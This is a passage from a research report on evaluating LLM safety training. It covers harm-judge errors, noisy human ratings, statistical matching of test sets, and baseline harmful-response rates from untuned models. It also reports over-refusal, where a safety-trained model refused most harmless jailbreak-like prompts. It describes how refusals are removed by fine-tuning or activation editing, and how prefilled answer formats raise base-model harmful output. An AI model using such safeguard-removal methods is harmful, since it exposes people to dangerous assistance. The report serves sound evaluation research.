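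Other judges of harmful answers also have problems. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nearly 20 judges and metrics scored harmful answers above harmless ones. It compared rankings because some judges answer yes or no, while others rate on five levels or from 1 to 10. The best existing method scored 0.823 out of 1. Surprisingly, ROUGE and METEOR, two old measures of word overlap with a reference answer, did better than judges based on language models.

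The language-model judges tended to overrate the harm in answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful. This could easily affect a generalization gap, because a model that has less knowledge of the held-out topics may produce more of these empty answers, and the judge will count some of them as harmful.

### Whether people rank requests as expected

Human ratings are the usual standard for checking graders, but they are also noisy. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts that about 100 people had rated. In four pairs, one prompt should have been rated more harmful because it had a more vulnerable target, more graphic detail, a broader scope or no stated safety purpose. They considered the prompts in the other three pairs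 equivalent apart from wording.

| What differed between the prompts | Lower mean rating | Higher mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of student records requested | 28.4 | 51.1 |
| Age of the children targeted for grooming | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| Graphic detail about cruelty to a cat | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| Stated safety purpose in a self-injury question | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Wording only, sabotaging a nuclear reactor | 64.7 | 79.6 |
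| Wording only, finding flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Wording only, education of bank executives | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The averages followed the expected order in all four pairs that had one, but only the student records pair differed by more than 15 points. Individual raters followed the expected order by more than 15 points in only 27.0% of cases, gave scores within 15 points of each other in 65.1%, and reversed the order by more than 15 points in 7.9%. Near-ties may not be mistakes, because someone who gives 95 to a request about grooming teenagers has little room to rate one about younger children higher.

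The reactor pair is more troubling because both prompts ask how to push a reactor past its safety systems, yet their average ratings differ by about 15 points, more than in three of the four pairs with a real difference in content. One person rated the two prompts 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the phrase "ignoring alarms" in the higher-rated prompt arguably sounds more reckless. Even so, if people with different writing styles wrote the two test sets, a difference of a few points in average severity could easily be due to style.

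Ratings also depend on who gives them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If different groups rate the in-distribution and held-out sets, a difference between the groups can look like a difference in severity between the sets.

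### Rating intent separately

The self-injury pair shows why researchers should rate severity and intent separately. Both prompts ask which household objects people use to hurt themselves, but one adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to consider that version less harmful. But if severity means the harm that a full answer could do, the two should get nearly the same score, because the information is much the same. The added sentence only makes the request look more innocent. A single harm rating mixes these two properties, and raters may weigh them differently.

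Yuan and colleagues labelled intent separately, using a model that was given the conversation without the final answer to classify requests as benign, dual-use or malicious. They note that the model errs towards caution, labelling some arguably dual-use requests as malicious. These errors would matter more if they were more frequent in one test set than the other, which might happen if one set had more technical questions. The three labels are also a coarse measure of ambiguity, since a request that is usually innocent and one with a single far-fetched innocent reading could both count as dual-use.

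### A protocol for rating two test sets

Researchers should shuffle the two sets together and have the same people rate both without knowing which set each request came from. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used similar precautions when they collected 82,256 ratings of model answers. Their raters did not know which model had written an answer and never rated answers to prompts they had written themselves. Blinding will be imperfect if the two sets have recognisable styles, so it is worth checking at the end whether raters can guess where a sample of requests came from.

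For severity, raters should consider the worst full answer and ignore how likely the user is to be malicious. For ambiguity, they should judge how plausible an innocent reading is and ignore how bad the consequences would be. Researchers should probably collect the two ratings in separate sessions, or from different people, so that one doesn't influence the other. At least one group should include people who know the subject, since a layperson may not recognise a dangerous chemistry question.

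Every rater should also score a shared set of anchor requests that covers the whole scale, and score it again in later sessions. These scores show whether some raters are stricter than others and whether standards drift over time. Ford and colleagues used 17 raters for an older generation of models and 12 for the newer one. Their statistical model allows for differences between individual raters, but if the second group was stricter as a whole, the newer models could look more harmful than they are. Anchors rated by both groups would show whether the second group was stricter. Some anchors should be reworded versions of the same request, to measure how much wording alone changes the scores.

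Each request needs several independent ratings. Researchers should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their ratings, because a consensus reached afterwards doesn't show how noisy the original ratings were. They should report agreement separately for severity and ambiguity and for each test set, preferably using a weighted kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more. If agreement is low, sets matched on these ratings may still differ in true severity. If a language model does most of the rating, researchers should compare its ratings with human ratings on a random sample from each set, and publish its misses and false alarms at every severity level.

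## What replicated benchmarks teach about matching

Researchers can match two rated test sets by choosing requests from one so that its ratings are distributed like the other's. Two well-known experiments outside safety show what can go wrong with this and how to check the result. In both, researchers built a new test set to imitate an old one because they suspected that models did well on the old one partly through long exposure to it. The models they tested are obsolete, but the same statistical problems arise in safety tests.

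### ImageNet-v2

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard task is to sort images into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" or "throne". By 2018, researchers had spent years tuning models against the same test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-v2, a new test set of 10,000 images built by following the original procedure as closely as possible.

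The makers of ImageNet had downloaded candidate images and paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues did the same with 208,145 images from the photo site Flickr. Workers saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that belonged to a named class. At least ten workers judged each candidate, and the grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the same people rated old and new images together. The share of workers who tick an image is its selection frequency, and a low value suggests that the image is confusing or mislabeled.

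The team then matched the sets class by class. They divided selection frequencies into five bins, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and counted how many of each class's original images fell into each bin. If 40% of the original goldfish images were in the 0.6–0.8 bin, they took four of the ten new goldfish images from candidates in that bin. They ran no models on the new images until the set was finished. Its average selection frequency was 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.71 of the original images.

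Accuracy nevertheless fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. Tuning to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have hurt the newest models most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder, so they drew two more test sets from the same candidate images with different rules for selection frequency.

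| How the team chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original, bin by bin | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled images from the same source, but average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. Safety researchers similarly decide how clearly harmful a request must be to enter a test set.

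### The reanalysis

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-v2 to the matching. The study collected 40 new judgements for every ImageNet-v2 image and for a sample of the original ones. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the ImageNet-v2 images. Both figures were higher than in the first measurement, probably because the second study admitted only workers with a good record. But ImageNet-v2 was now 4.5 points behind, after being 2 points ahead in the first measurement.

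The team then estimated how accurate the models would have been on ImageNet-v2 if its images had matched the originals in true selection frequency. Weighting the new images by their 40-worker frequencies reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because frequencies based on 40 judgements are still noisy, the team also tried two ways of removing the noise's effect. The jackknife, which estimates bias from how the result changes when one rater is left out, gave a gap of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies behind the observed votes gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. The three estimates rest on different assumptions, but in each of them imperfect matching accounts for at least half of the drop, and in the last it accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

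The remaining 3.6 points may include a real failure to generalize, but they could also have other causes. Some workers tick more images than others regardless of what the images show, and the correction doesn't account for this. The original images had also passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only one. A safety team could easily have the same problem if its in-distribution requests had already passed a developer's quality filter and its held-out requests had not.

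### Why matching on noisy ratings falls short

Engstrom and colleagues explain the mechanism with coins. If you flip 10,000 fair coins ten times each, about ten of them will land heads every time. Those ten perfectly match rigged coins that always land heads. No further analysis of the same flips can tell the two kinds apart, but flipping the coins again would quickly reveal which are fair.

Selection frequencies behave in the same way. Many of the Flickr candidates were poor images, so a candidate with a high score was fairly likely to have been overrated by its ten workers. An ImageNet image with the same score was less likely to have been overrated, because ImageNet's makers had already selected it for quality. The meaning of a noisy score therefore depends on the pool the item came from, and the matched images will be worse than their scores indicate even if workers overrate images as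 often as they underrate them.

A simple model shows how large the effect is. Let *s* be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Suppose that in the candidate pool *s* follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the target set, which the new set should imitate, *s* follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* + 1 and *b*. This is the pool's curve multiplied by *s* and rescaled, so images with high *s* make up more of the target set than of the pool.

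Perfect matching would therefore accept each candidate with a probability proportional to *s*. But researchers don't know *s*. They know only that *k* out of *n* raters ticked the image, so they accept it according to how much more common *k* ticks are in the target set than in the pool. For these distributions, that ratio is proportional to *k* + *a*. An image with true frequency *s* gets *ns* ticks on average, which gives:

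chance of acceptance ∝ *ns* + *a*

The *ns* part selects images correctly. The constant *a* admits images whatever their quality, so it contributes a random sample of the pool. The matched set is a mixture of the two:

matched set = *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*) × target + (*a* + *b*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*) × candidate pool

With *a* = *b* = 2, the average true frequency is 0.5 in the pool and 0.6 in the target set.

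| Raters per image | Share of the difference closed | Average true frequency of the matched set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 0.543 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 91% | 0.591 |

Engstrom and colleagues offer this model only as an illustration, but they found that its predictions held in Recht and colleagues' original data. When they matched with five workers' judgements per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14. They also used judgements from workers who played no part in the matching to remove the worst candidates from the pool, then matched again. The observed selection frequency of the resulting set was almost unchanged, but models scored about 3 points higher on it. That could not happen if images with the same observed selection frequency were equally good whatever pool they came from.

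### Matching on severity

Raters usually score severity on a scale instead of casting votes, but the same thing happens. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for how far an item's true value falls short, on average, of its score *y*:

expected shortfall = (1 − λ)(*y* − μ) + λ*c*

Here μ is the average of the pool, *c* is any constant bias in the scores, and λ is their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences.

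Suppose a held-out set has an average severity of 7 out of 10, and a researcher wants to match it using requests from a large in-distribution pool with an average of 4. The ratings have a reliability of 0.7 within each group and no constant bias. A held-out request that scores 7 has an expected true severity of 7, but a pool request with the same score has an expected true severity of 6.1, because it is 3 points above its pool's average and 30% of that distance is probably rating error. If the researcher matches the whole distribution of scores, the two sets will have the same average rating but still differ by about 0.9 points in true severity, which is 30% of the original 3-point difference.

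The same arithmetic applies to ratings of ambiguity or any other property. The remaining difference has the same direction as the original one, so part of the measured generalization gap will still be a composition effect.

More raters help if their errors are independent. If three raters per request give a reliability of 0.7, twelve would give about 0.9, and the leftover difference would shrink from 0.9 points to 0.3. Running one language-model grader twelve times would probably help much less, because it is likely to misjudge the same request in the same way each time. *Decision System Engineering* divides the error of a panel of reviewers into a part shared by all panels, a part specific to one panel, and the reviewers' individual errors. Adding reviewers to a panel reduces only the individual errors.

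The best safeguard is to have fresh raters rate the requests again after matching, because the ratings used for matching can hide a remaining difference. Engstrom and colleagues tried this on the original ImageNet-v2 data by matching with five workers' judgements and keeping the others aside. Both sets averaged 0.71 on the judgements used for matching. On the judgements kept aside, the original images still averaged 0.71, but the new ones averaged 0.69.

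A safety team could collect ten ratings for each request, match the two sets on five of them and compare the sets on the other five. If the sets differ in that comparison, the team can adjust each score for its pool and match again. In the example above, a request from the pool needs a score of about 8.3, not 7, to have an expected true severity of 7. The team should then check the new match with unused ratings, because selecting on the second five would bias those ratings too.

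A good match requires more than equal averages on fresh ratings. For example, one set could contain only moderately severe requests, and the other a mix of trivial and catastrophic ones. Telling these sets apart requires several fresh ratings per request. Fresh raters from the same population will also repeat any error that the population shares.

Some researchers avoid noisy ratings by matching on properties that a computer can count. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) pairs each task in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, with an unused bug fix from the same software project. The paired tasks are similar in date, problem description length and fix complexity, and the team paired them without seeing any model's answers. Such properties can be counted precisely but may have little to do with difficulty.

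### GSM1k

GSM1k, a set of 1,205 grade-school arithmetic problems, was also matched to GSM8k on countable properties. GSM8k is a widely used public benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021, and GSM1k was built to test whether language models had memorised its problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how human writers at the company Scale AI produced the new problems without help from language models.

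Each writer saw three GSM8k problems with the same number of solution steps and wrote a new one with that number. The requested step counts followed GSM8k's distribution. Zhang and colleagues admit that step count is only a rough measure of difficulty. Models also make more mistakes with large numbers, and the new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8k's, so the team discarded 170 of the 1,375 finished problems to match the answer sizes.

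One of three checks on how well GSM1k matched GSM8k was an odd-one-out test. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems saw five at a time, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for finding the new one. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, where guessing would give 20%. If the attempts were independent, the true rate was probably below about 24%, which means that people could reliably recognise at most about one new problem in twenty. This rules out any obvious difference in style or subject matter, but not a difference in difficulty, because a problem can look typical and still be harder than average.

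The team also tested difficulty directly by having fourteen people solve as many GSM8k problems as they could in 15 minutes, then repeating the exercise with GSM1k. People solved an average of 4.07 problems on GSM8k and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems seemed, if anything, slightly easier. But these averages come from only about 57 and 61 solved problems. If the two exercises are treated as separate samples, the data are compatible with people solving anywhere from half a problem fewer to one problem more on GSM1k, on average. The test rules out a drastic difference in difficulty for people, but not a difference of 10%. It also measures speed under pressure, whereas the models had as much time as they needed.

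The last check used two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have memorised GSM8k because their training data predates it. If the new problems were harder for language models in general, these two should have done worse on them, but Zhang and colleagues found minimal difference. In principle this is the most relevant check, since it measures difficulty for a model without the exposure under study, much like a baseline rate in safety testing. However, models this weak probably solve few problems in either set, and two scores near zero will be close together even if one set is considerably harder.

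The results for newer models are better evidence than any of these checks that GSM1k is not simply harder than GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and the Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. If GSM1k were harder, it should have lowered the scores of all models of similar ability. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to show larger drops, as we would expect if they had seen it in training, though the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues still warn that the two sets, though highly similar, are not identically distributed.

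The odd-one-out test is useful for checking new requests against older ones in the same category of harm, for example when a developer replaces test requests that have leaked into training data. A safety researcher can't apply it to a held-out category, because anyone can tell a request about nerve agents from one about tax fraud.

### Harder or merely different

If a model does worse on a new test set, the set may contain more hard cases of a familiar kind, or it may contain something the model has not learned to handle. The pattern across models gives some indication of which. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill:

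accuracy = Φ((skill − average difficulty)/√(σ² + 1))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and σ is the standard deviation of difficulty. Raising the average difficulty lowers every classifier's accuracy but preserves their ranking, much as with ImageNet-v2.

However, the drops are not equal in percentage points. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 2% of in-distribution requests and another to 20%, and a harder held-out set lowers the number inside Φ by 0.5 for both. Their harmful response rates rise to 6% and 37%, so the same change in difficulty produces generalization gaps of 4 and 17 points. If a model was safer to start with, its smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that it generalizes better.

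A stable ranking doesn't prove that a new set is merely harder, because all the models may share a weakness. Recht and colleagues found signs of this in a parallel experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on their new test set. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for the models, and on average did no worse on the new ones. Neural networks trained to tell the two sets apart were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely above chance. The new images seem to have been harder for the classifiers but not for people, so neither human ratings nor a failure to distinguish two sets can establish that they are equally difficult for a model.

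Rankings do sometimes change. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites work by Phang and colleagues on test sets filtered using a model as an adversary. Every model found these sets harder, but the order of the models depended on which adversary did the filtering, and a model ranked lower when the adversary was its own pretrained base. This suggests that the filtering selected for the adversary's particular weaknesses as well as generally hard cases. Phang and colleagues suggest that the order may also have changed because scores moved closer to chance, where small differences can easily reorder models.

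Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tried to separate the two explanations image by image. They trained several copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and averaged the probabilities that the copies assigned to each of the ten classes. An image's confusion score is the entropy of these averages, which measures how evenly they are spread, averaged over the course of training. The score is zero if every copy always gives the same class a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if every copy always gives all ten classes equal probability. The mean score was 0.357 on the original test set and between 0.538 and 0.640 on three newer ones.

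They then sorted the original test images into groups by confusion score, measured accuracy in each group, and averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of a newer set. This predicts how a model would do if the newer set differed only in having more confusing images. The predictions came close for Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 set, which suggests most of the accuracy drop on that set came from a larger share of confusing images. The predictions were worst for CINIC-10, which has many wrong labels.

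The method misses errors that the networks make confidently. All the copies may label a plane as a ship because it is flying over the sea, and the image then gets a low confusion score. A safety test could have the same problem. If several models all comply with a harmful request because it looks like routine office work, their agreement makes the request look easy when it is very hard to refuse.

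A high confusion score is also ambiguous. An image may confuse the networks because it is blurred or because the training data contained nothing like it, and weighting by the score treats both cases as difficulty.

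## Using untuned models to measure how hard a test set is

The GSM1k paper checked the new test's difficulty on two models too old to have seen the original problems. A safety test can do the same by running an untuned model, one without the safety training under test, on both the in-distribution and held-out sets. The model's harmful response rate on each set is that set's baseline rate. If the baseline rate is 40% on the in-distribution set and 80% on the held-out set, the held-out requests were more likely to draw harmful answers before training, and some of the gap that remains after training is probably due to the content of the requests.

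### Calculating the comparison

The natural choice of untuned model is the one the safety training started from, because it differs from the safety-trained model only in that training. Both models answer every request in both sets, preferably several times, because answers vary from run to run. The prompt format, sampling settings and judge must be the same for both sets.

Small differences in format can greatly change a base model's harmful response rate. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave a base model 200 unsafe prompts, fixed the first few characters of its answers and let it write the rest. When the answer began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", the harmful response rate was 0.2%. With the same word but different punctuation and spacing, it was 42.4%. Because a baseline rate depends on both the model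 and the format, researchers should check that the comparison between the two test sets holds under several formats.

There are three common ways to compare the baseline rate *b* with the trained model's rate *p*:

reduction in percentage points = *b* − *p*

relative reduction = 1 − *p*/*b*

difference in log-odds = ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The relative reduction is the share of harmful answers that training eliminated. The odds in the third formula are the number of harmful answers per safe answer, so a drop from 50% to 10% harmful answers changes the log-odds as much as a drop from 90% to 50%. The relative reduction is 80% for the first drop and 44% for the second.

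### The curriculum-training study

Kumar and colleagues tested their models on three held-out benchmarks before and after safety training, which provides the data for all three calculations. The figures below are for standard DPO, the study's baseline for methods that present training examples in order of difficulty.

| Model and benchmark | Baseline rate | Trained rate | Reduction in points | Relative reduction | Difference in log-odds |
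|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, SORRY-Bench | 90.0% | 28.9% | 61.1 | 68% | 3.10 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, AdvBench | 93.8% | 15.6% | 78.2 | 83% | 4.40 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, HEx-PHI | 92.7% | 22.1% | 70.6 | 76% | 3.80 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, SORRY-Bench | 74.2% | 17.8% | 56.4 | 76% | 2.59 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, AdvBench | 73.1% | 2.1% | 71.0 | 97% | 4.84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, HEx-PHI | 74.3% | 10.9% | 63.4 | 85% | 3.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, SORRY-Bench | 85.3% | 35.2% | 50.1 | 59% | 2.37 |
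| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 94.4% | 45.9% | 48.5 | 51% | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, HEx-PHI | 86.3% | 33.3% | 53.0 | 61% | 2.54 |

By all three measures, training helped LLaMA and Yi most on AdvBench and least on SORRY-Bench. Yi's baseline rates are within 1.2 points of one another, but its rates after training range from 2.1% to 17.8%, so the baseline explains almost none of the difference between benchmarks.

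For Qwen, training helped least on AdvBench according to the first two measures but most according to the third. The log-odds result depends heavily on the roughly 29 of 520 AdvBench prompts that the untuned model answered safely. If it had answered 52 safely, its baseline rate would have been 90%, the difference in log-odds would have been 2.36, and AdvBench would have shown the smallest improvement on this measure instead of the largest. The relative reduction would barely have changed, at 49%. This makes the relative reduction a better choice when baselines are close to 100%, though it becomes unstable when they are close to zero. If the measures give different answers about which set improved more, researchers should report that instead of choosing one measure.

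In the table, AdvBench is the hardest benchmark only for Qwen. That result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points across three training runs, but AdvBench was also Qwen's hardest benchmark in a separate run on a slightly different split of the data. The ranking also depends on the training data. When Kumar and colleagues trained the same untuned LLaMA model on a different corpus about four times as large, AdvBench went from easiest to hardest, although the baseline rates stayed the same. The trained model's harmful response rates were 74.8% on AdvBench, 71.3% on HEx-PHI and 70.4% on SORRY-Bench.

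The study's two measures of how far the benchmarks are from the training data don't predict these results well either. Its classifier separated AdvBench from the training prompts most easily and HEx-PHI least easily, yet LLaMA and Yi did best on AdvBench. Harmful response rates tended to be higher in categories with less training data, but there were clear exceptions. Child sexual abuse made up 0.9% of the training prompts and drew no harmful answers after standard DPO. Prompts that were not clearly harmful made up 10.6% of the training data but had the highest rate of any category, 51.8%. Kumar and colleagues do not give the untuned models' rates by category, which would show whether these differences existed before training.

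They also don't give harmful response rates for the in-distribution set, which are needed to calculate a generalization gap. They could get these rates with little extra work by having the untuned and trained models answer the 2,185 in-distribution test prompts and passing the answers to the same judge.

Even with a single judge, errors can affect the untuned and trained models differently. Kumar and colleagues had people label 100 answers that the judge had called harmful and 100 that it had called safe. The people disagreed with one of the "harmful" labels and 13 of the "safe" ones. Safe labels are rare for an untuned model and common for a trained one, so missed harm could distort the trained model's rate much more. If 13% of all answers that the judge called safe were harmful, the trained LLaMA's rate on AdvBench would rise from 16% to about 26%, and the relative reduction would fall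 from 83% to 72%. The real error is uncertain because the sample mixed answers from untuned and trained models.

### A comparison with both sets

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* used the same measure on requests from its training source and from elsewhere, so the two can be fully compared. The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had its developer's safety training. In one version, the team trained this model further on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, alternating them with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. WildJailbreak's test requests can serve as the in-distribution set, and disguised harmful requests from WildGuardMix can serve as the held-out set.

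The team also trained a control model for the same number of steps on ordinary harmless prompts. Any extra training can weaken a model's refusals, and the control shows how much.

| | WildJailbreak (in-distribution) | WildGuardMix (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| Control model | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Safety-trained model | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Relative reduction from starting model | 56% | 9% |
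| Relative reduction from control model | 63% | 42% |

The generalization gap is −2.2 points, which seems to show that the training generalized perfectly. But WildGuardMix was much easier to begin with, and the training removed only 9% of the harmful answers there, compared with 56% on WildJailbreak. If the relative reduction had been the same on both sets, the held-out rate would have been:

expected held-out rate = 3.2% × (5.1/11.5) = 1.4%

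The actual rate was 2.9%, so the negative gap was hiding a possible failure to generalize.

This failure looks smaller against the control model. Training on harmless prompts raised the harmful response rate on both sets, but proportionally more on WildGuardMix. With the control as the baseline, the expected held-out rate is 1.9%. In the same experiment on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reduction from the control was 78% on both sets, with no sign of a failure to generalize. The 8B rates are so low that a few prompts could change the result considerably, so the evidence of a failure is weak. Still, a control like this is a better baseline than the starting model for isolating the effect of the safety examples, because harmless training can itself change the rate. On ClearHarm, it raised the 8B model's rate from 1.1% to 8.1%.

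Researchers should also test both models on harmless requests, because a model can get a low harmful response rate by refusing everything, or everything written in a certain style. When the team trained another version of the 8B model only on the hardest disguised requests, its harmful response rate on WildJailbreak fell to 2.1%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%.

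### Choosing an untuned model

Many safety-trained models have no obvious untuned version, because developers mix safety examples with other training. Researchers who did not train the model generally have to choose between a base model, a helpful-only model and a model whose refusals someone has removed.

A base model has not been trained to answer requests, so it may repeat a request or continue it with more questions. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) got around this by rewriting harmful requests as unfinished text for the model to complete. The paper compared two base models with 1.7 billion parameters each. One had standard pretraining. The other was pretrained for safety, on data that included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, examples of refusals and moral lessons, and unsafe passages marked with a warning tag. The standard model completed 44%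 of the prompts harmfully, and the safety-pretrained model 11%.

Neither model had undergone safety tuning after pretraining, yet one gave a baseline four times as high as the other, so a base model is not a neutral measure of difficulty. The developer's description of the pretraining data may not help much in predicting the baseline, either. Maini and colleagues found that a model pretrained on only the safest web text ended up slightly less safe than one pretrained on unfiltered text, at 43.8% against 38.8%. These are not baseline rates, because they were measured after safety tuning and further training on arithmetic, but they show that removing harmful text from the pretraining data can make a model less safe.

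Differences between base models can also disappear after tuning. Maini and colleagues found that safety tuning brought all their models' scores close to zero on standard harmful requests. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) later tested three safety-tuned models of the same size on the completion prompts and on another set of direct requests, and all three scored close to zero on both. A test set can be hard enough to give useful baseline rates but too easy to distinguish between safety-tuned models.

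Base models also refuse many harmful instructions. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. The team counted only answers that opened with common refusal phrases as refusals, so the true figures may be higher. The base models' other answers were not necessarily harmful, since some were probably nonsense.

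These base models may refuse because ChatGPT's refusals have spread across the web and into pretraining data. If so, the models have already had a little refusal training, and more of it on topics that people often ask chatbots about. However, LLaMA 1 7B, one of the three models, was pretrained on data from before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half the requests. Many of its refusals were statements that it didn't understand or didn't know how. Kissane and colleagues call these refusals "incompetent" and suspect that such phrases were already common online.

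A commenter on the post reported a similar check on Pythia 12B, an older base model. It refused 13% of the requests in a plain format, but 100% when the prompt introduced it as an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The test was informal, but like Wang and colleagues' result, it suggests that the prompt format can determine whether a base model seems safe.

A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It is convenient for comparisons because it works with ordinary chat prompts, but developers rarely release such models. A helpful-only model may still have learned to refuse during pretraining, so researchers who have one should check its answers for refusals before treating it as untuned.

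The remaining option is to remove a model's refusals, as in the versions that Kumar and colleagues used. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, both by further training and by editing the model to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal. Most of the Llama models originally complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, but complied with up to 95% once their safeguards were removed.

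Further training usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, while editing had little effect. A judge that counts only useful answers as harmful could therefore give the two resulting models different baseline rates, even if both complied equally often. In the discussion of Kissane and colleagues' post, someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities reported the opposite pattern for extremely harmful requests, where further training usually produced better answers than other ways around a refusal. This person gave no data, but trivia may well be a poor guide to how well a model answers such requests.

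Dombrowski and colleagues measure a model's willingness and ability separately. They multiply the share of dangerous requests that the model complies with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related science. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. If both models complied with 90% of requests, their scores would be about 0.50 and 0.77. The product is only a rough estimate, because a model may know less about the requests it complies with than about the multiple-choice questions. Measuring accuracy separately on each test set's topics would still help show whether a difference in baseline rates comes from the model's knowledge.

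Since each option has weaknesses, researchers should use at least two. If the held-out set is harder for both a base model and a model with its refusals removed, that is much stronger evidence than either result alone.

### Low baselines that reflect a lack of ability

A low baseline rate can also mean that the model cannot give a harmful answer. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a major West African language, and it gave no harmful answers. They call it an untuned base model because they had not yet trained it on Hausa safety data, although its developer had already tuned it to follow instructions.

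The judge rated the language of 96.2% of these refusals as low quality, and Lemofouet and colleagues found that the model often failed to engage with the prompt. On 200 harmless prompts, its helpfulness score was only 25.6%, with each partly helpful answer counting as half. This conflicts with the study's finding that only 9.6% of answers to harmless prompts were refusals. The judge's three labels imply that all the other answers were at least partly helpful, which would make the score at least 45%. One of these numbers may be wrong, but the main conclusion does not depend on them because language quality was rated separately.

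The study then trained four versions of the model on Hausa safety examples, and each also refused every harmful prompt. If a researcher used these prompts as a held-out set, the harmful response rate would be zero before and after training, so the difference in points would be zero and the other two measures would be undefined. These zeros would not show that the requests are easy to refuse or that training on English requests generalizes to Hausa, because a model that wrote better Hausa might comply with many of the requests.

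The same thing can happen in English if a held-out set asks for specialist knowledge that the untuned model lacks. Researchers can check for this by giving the model harmless questions in the same language and field, at a similar technical level. If it can't answer those, its baseline rate is weak evidence of how hard the harmful requests are to refuse.

### High baselines and recognising harm

Two test sets can both have baselines close to 100% even if one is much harder for a safety-trained model. This is because a model without refusal training will answer almost any request, whether the harm is overt or ambiguous.

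In the earlier example of overt and borderline requests, the safety-trained model's rates on the two sets were 5.6% and 12.8% purely because the sets mixed the two kinds of request in different proportions. If an untuned model gives harmful answers to 95% of both kinds, its baseline rate is 95% on both sets, and the relative reductions are 94% and 87%. The sets then look equally hard, so a researcher would wrongly attribute the whole 7.2-point gap to a failure to generalize.

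This happens because a baseline rate measures a model's willingness and ability to answer, not how hard it is to recognise that a request is harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) gives evidence that a model can comply with harmful requests while still containing the information needed to identify them. The study examined three coding models before and after training that made them do so. Simple classifiers used only the models' internal activity to distinguish 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. After the training, the models complied with most harmful requests, but the classifiers still scored above 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers may have relied partly on topic or wording, so the result does not prove that the models understood which requests were harmful. It does show that compliance alone is not evidence that a model failed to recognise harm.

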